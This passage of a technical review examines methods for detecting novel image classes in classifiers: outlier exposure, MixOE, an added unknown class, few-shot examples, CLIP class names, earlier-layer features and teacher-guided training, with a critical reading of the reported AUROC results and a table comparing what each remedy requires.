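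Outliers can also be too close to the test classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, criticise an earlier study that used labelled ImageNet images as outliers and then tested on bird species and dog breeds that overlapped with them. Such a test measures recognition of classes the network has already seen.

### Mixed outliers for fine-grained classes

To avoid this overlap, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues filtered their outliers and tested on held-out classes from four datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each dataset had between 90 and 200 known classes and between 12 and 55 novel ones. For each dataset, images from the other three served as coarse OOD data.

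At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, most detectors rejected more than about 80% of the coarse images, but on three of the four datasets every detector rejected less than 30% of the images from the held-out classes. Outlier exposure and two of its variants consistently improved coarse detection, but on the held-out classes they did not reliably beat the softmax baseline of an ordinary classifier.

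A two-dimensional plot of the features suggests why. The outliers surrounded the coarse images, but many held-out birds or cars lay near or inside the clusters of known classes, where there were few outliers.

Their remedy, MixOE, fills this gap by mixing each outlier with a known image. In the simplest version, it blends the pixels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_{\text{in}}+\frac{1-\lambda}{C}\mathbf 1 .$$

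Another version pastes a piece of one image into the other. The target $\tilde y$ trains the classifier to be less confident as the outlier's share grows. With 200 bird species and $\lambda=0.6$, the target assigns 60.2% to the correct species and 0.2% to each of the others.

MixOE spreads the remaining probability over all the classes instead of treating the mixed image as evidence for a second class, as the CutMix training that harmed detection in Jia and colleagues' experiments did.

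Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues report that fine-tuning with MixOE matched or improved detection on all four datasets, most notably for the held-out classes. The method still adds no information about particular new species. Blending a sparrow with a photograph of a chair doesn't show the network what a finch looks like, and the network could learn to detect blended images without learning anything about birds. The improvement suggests that lowering confidence around the known classes also lowers it for some new species, but there is no guarantee that it will for a finch whose features match a known sparrow's.

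### Accuracy lost to outlier exposure

Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at recognising known classes in a new style. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from TIN-597, an auxiliary image set. They then tested both models on images of CIFAR-10's classes from three sources: corrupted CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, and the nine matching classes of STL-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on these tests, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

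Training on outliers must have changed which class the classifier ranked first for many images, as well as lowering its confidence, because a less confident classifier can still rank the right class first. A restyled truck may share features with the outliers, for which the network has learned to favour no class. Li and colleagues averaged three training runs but used only one outlier set and one value of $\alpha$, so other choices might reduce accuracy less.

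Detection improved on most of the novel datasets but not on handwritten digits. This far-OOD failure has the same cause as the near-OOD ones, since training on the outliers did not teach the network how to handle digits.

### An added "unknown" class

A classifier can also assign outliers to an extra "unknown" class, $C+1$, instead of spreading their probability over the $C$ known classes. The probability of this extra class is the novelty score.

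Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They trained a ResNet-18 on two known CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. The network recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. It had learned a boundary that separated cups and skyscrapers from the known classes, but animals other than porcupines fell on the known side.

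With only two outlier classes, the test is close to a worst case. Li and colleagues also measured the similarity between classes by applying BERT, a language model, to the class names. For "mouse", the measure may partly reflect the computer device, which is associated with keyboards, rather than the animal.

Fort and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, where the outliers come from the same classes the detector has to find. They trained a linear classifier on the features of their fine-tuned transformer, with outputs for the 100 known CIFAR-100 classes and the 10 novel CIFAR-10 classes. Their familiarity score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the known classes. One example of each novel class, or ten images in all, raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten examples of each raised it to 99.5%. On the genomics task, ten examples of each novel class raised the AUROC from 77%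 to 86%.

The class names alone can also help. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text labels, so Fort and colleagues gave it the names of both the known and the novel classes. This method detected CIFAR-10 images among CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 94.8%, without training on either dataset. But the designer has to guess the right names for the novel classes, and CLIP must have learned what they refer to.

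### Features from an earlier layer

A detector can use earlier layers without any additional images. These layers mostly respond to colour, texture and simple shapes, which separate house numbers from photographs of animals but are less likely to separate a wolf from a dog.

Suppose a wolf differs from known dogs by 5 standard deviations in one of 512 last-layer directions. The earlier Mahalanobis distance formula for a shift along a few directions then gives an AUROC of 71%. Adding 128 directions from an earlier layer in which wolves and dogs look alike lowers the AUROC to 69%. If a far-OOD image also differs by 5 standard deviations in the earlier layer, the same addition raises its AUROC from 71% to 83%.

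Ray tested this combination on CIFAR-10. The network joins 128 features from the second of a ResNet-18's four stages with 512 from the last, and a trained layer reduces these 640 features to 512. The detector scales the resulting vector to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does. The small network described earlier, which is trained on noise and SVHN images, then computes the score. The table shows the AUROC for several versions.

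| Version | CIFAR-100 subset | SVHN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 89.7 | 89.9 | 98.6 |
| Both stages | 89.6 | 91.6 | 99.8 |
| Both stages, no SVHN images in training | 89.1 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| Both stages, no CenterLoss | 90.8 | 93.7 | 100.0 |

Ray credits the second stage with raising average AUROC by 2.1 points, but that figure compares the first row with the last. The first version appears to have used CenterLoss, and if so, the comparison changes two things. Compared with the second row, the earlier features add 1.8 points on house numbers, 1.2 on noise and nothing on the CIFAR-100 subset. The subset's 50 classes are all unrelated to CIFAR-10's, so the experiment provides no evidence that the earlier features help with truly near classes.

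Differences of a point or so could also be chance, since there was only one random seed. The method's lead over other detectors is hard to interpret because Ray applied those detectors to a separate network with an accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 93.1% for the network in the last row.

The design may also lose some of the information it adds. The layer that reduces the joined features to 512 is trained with the classification loss, so it may discard textures that don't help distinguish the known classes. Computing the distance directly on the earlier features would avoid this, but it would still add many irrelevant directions for near classes.

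### Teacher-guided training

A second network can supply the missing information during training. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, propose this for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Their earlier paper on domain feature collapse had argued that such classifiers lose the features that distinguish their domain from others. In the new method, a frozen DINOv2 transformer acts as the teacher:

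1. Compute the teacher's feature $u(x)$ for each training image, and the teacher's mean feature for each known class.
2. Remove the part of each feature that lies in the span of the centred class means. The residual $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ describes differences within classes, such as texture, lighting and style.
3. Add an auxiliary output to the classifier that predicts this residual from the classifier's own features. The loss becomes

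$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\big[1-\cos(g(h),u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier's feature and $g(h)$ is the prediction.

4. After training, discard the teacher and the auxiliary output, and apply any ordinary score to $h$.

To predict the residual, the classifier has to keep information it could discard if it were trained on class labels alone. The teacher has 384 features, and with six known classes step 2 removes at most five dimensions. The residual can therefore still contain traits that separate a new class from the known ones, even though it was designed to capture the domain.

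Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, holding out about a third of the classes in each. The table gives the average AUROC for a ResNet-50 with and without the teacher.

| Score | New classes, same domain (near) | Other domains (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.0 → 76.6 | 81.0 → 84.3 |
| Energy | 72.9 → 77.0 | 81.7 → 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4 → 77.6 | 91.2 → 95.6 |
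| Nearest neighbours | 72.2 → 72.9 | 87.4 → 92.4 |
| ViM | 73.7 → 78.0 | 90.8 → 95.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the teacher alone | 62.3 | 99.6 |

Gains in near detection are about as large as those in far detection for every score except nearest neighbours, but near detection remains poor. Catching 95% of the new classes from the same domain with Mahalanobis distance meant rejecting 70% of the known images without the teacher and 59% with it. For new classes from other domains, the figures were 26% and 14%.

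The teacher alone detects other domains almost perfectly but is weak on new classes. To catch 95% of the images of new colon tissue types, it had to reject every image of the known types. Its features identify a slide as tissue but don't separate the types well enough. If the deployed system can run a second network, a designer could keep the teacher alongside the classifier and use each for the kind of novelty it detects better.

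Average classification accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.2%. It rose 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food but fell 4.1 on yoga poses. Fewer errors on known images would alone raise AUROC, but by the rough correction used earlier, this accounts for less than half a point of the gain on near classes. The ordinary network classified only 53% of the food images correctly, so better ordinary training might also have closed part of the gap.

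The benefit also depends on the classifier, the score and the weight $\lambda$. When the classifier was a fine-tuned DINOv2, the teacher raised the near AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by only 1.3 points, probably because the two networks already shared most of their information. On satellite images, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the near AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from its highest value, 93.2%, to 89.3%, but raised that of NCI from 85.4% to 91.2%. A designer without examples of the novel classes would have trouble choosing the best $\lambda$.

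Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The nearest-neighbour error rate on other domains with the teacher is 20.1% in the text but 22.7% in the table. According to the text, the teacher also increased the number of directions carrying the feature variance on every dataset, but the average for waste photographs fell from 79 to 65.

### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ most in how much the designer has to know about the novel classes in advance.

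| Remedy | Other data | Retraining | Knowledge of the novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large image collection or a network trained on one | Fine-tuning | None, but overlap with the pretraining classes helps |
| Outlier exposure | Unlabelled outliers | The whole network | Enough to choose similar outliers |
| Mixed outliers | Unlabelled outliers | Fine-tuning | Less than for plain outlier exposure |
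| A few examples of each novel class | One to ten images per class | A small added classifier | The classes themselves |
| Names of the novel classes | A network such as CLIP | None | The names |
| Earlier layers | None | None for a distance on existing features | None |
| Teacher-guided training | A pretrained teacher | The whole network | None |

If someone can list the likely novel classes, a few photographs of each help most. A bird survey, for example, could collect pictures of species from neighbouring regions. In Fort and colleagues' version, only the small added classifier learns from such pictures, so the original classifier can keep labelling known species as before. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found when they trained the whole network on outliers.

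When nobody can list the novel classes, pretraining has the strongest near-OOD results of the remaining options, though some of those results are inflated by overlap between the pretraining classes and the novel ones. Pretraining is also easy to combine with the other options. Ten outlier images were enough for Fort and colleagues because the pretrained features already separated most of the classes. A network trained from scratch would learn much less from the same ten images.
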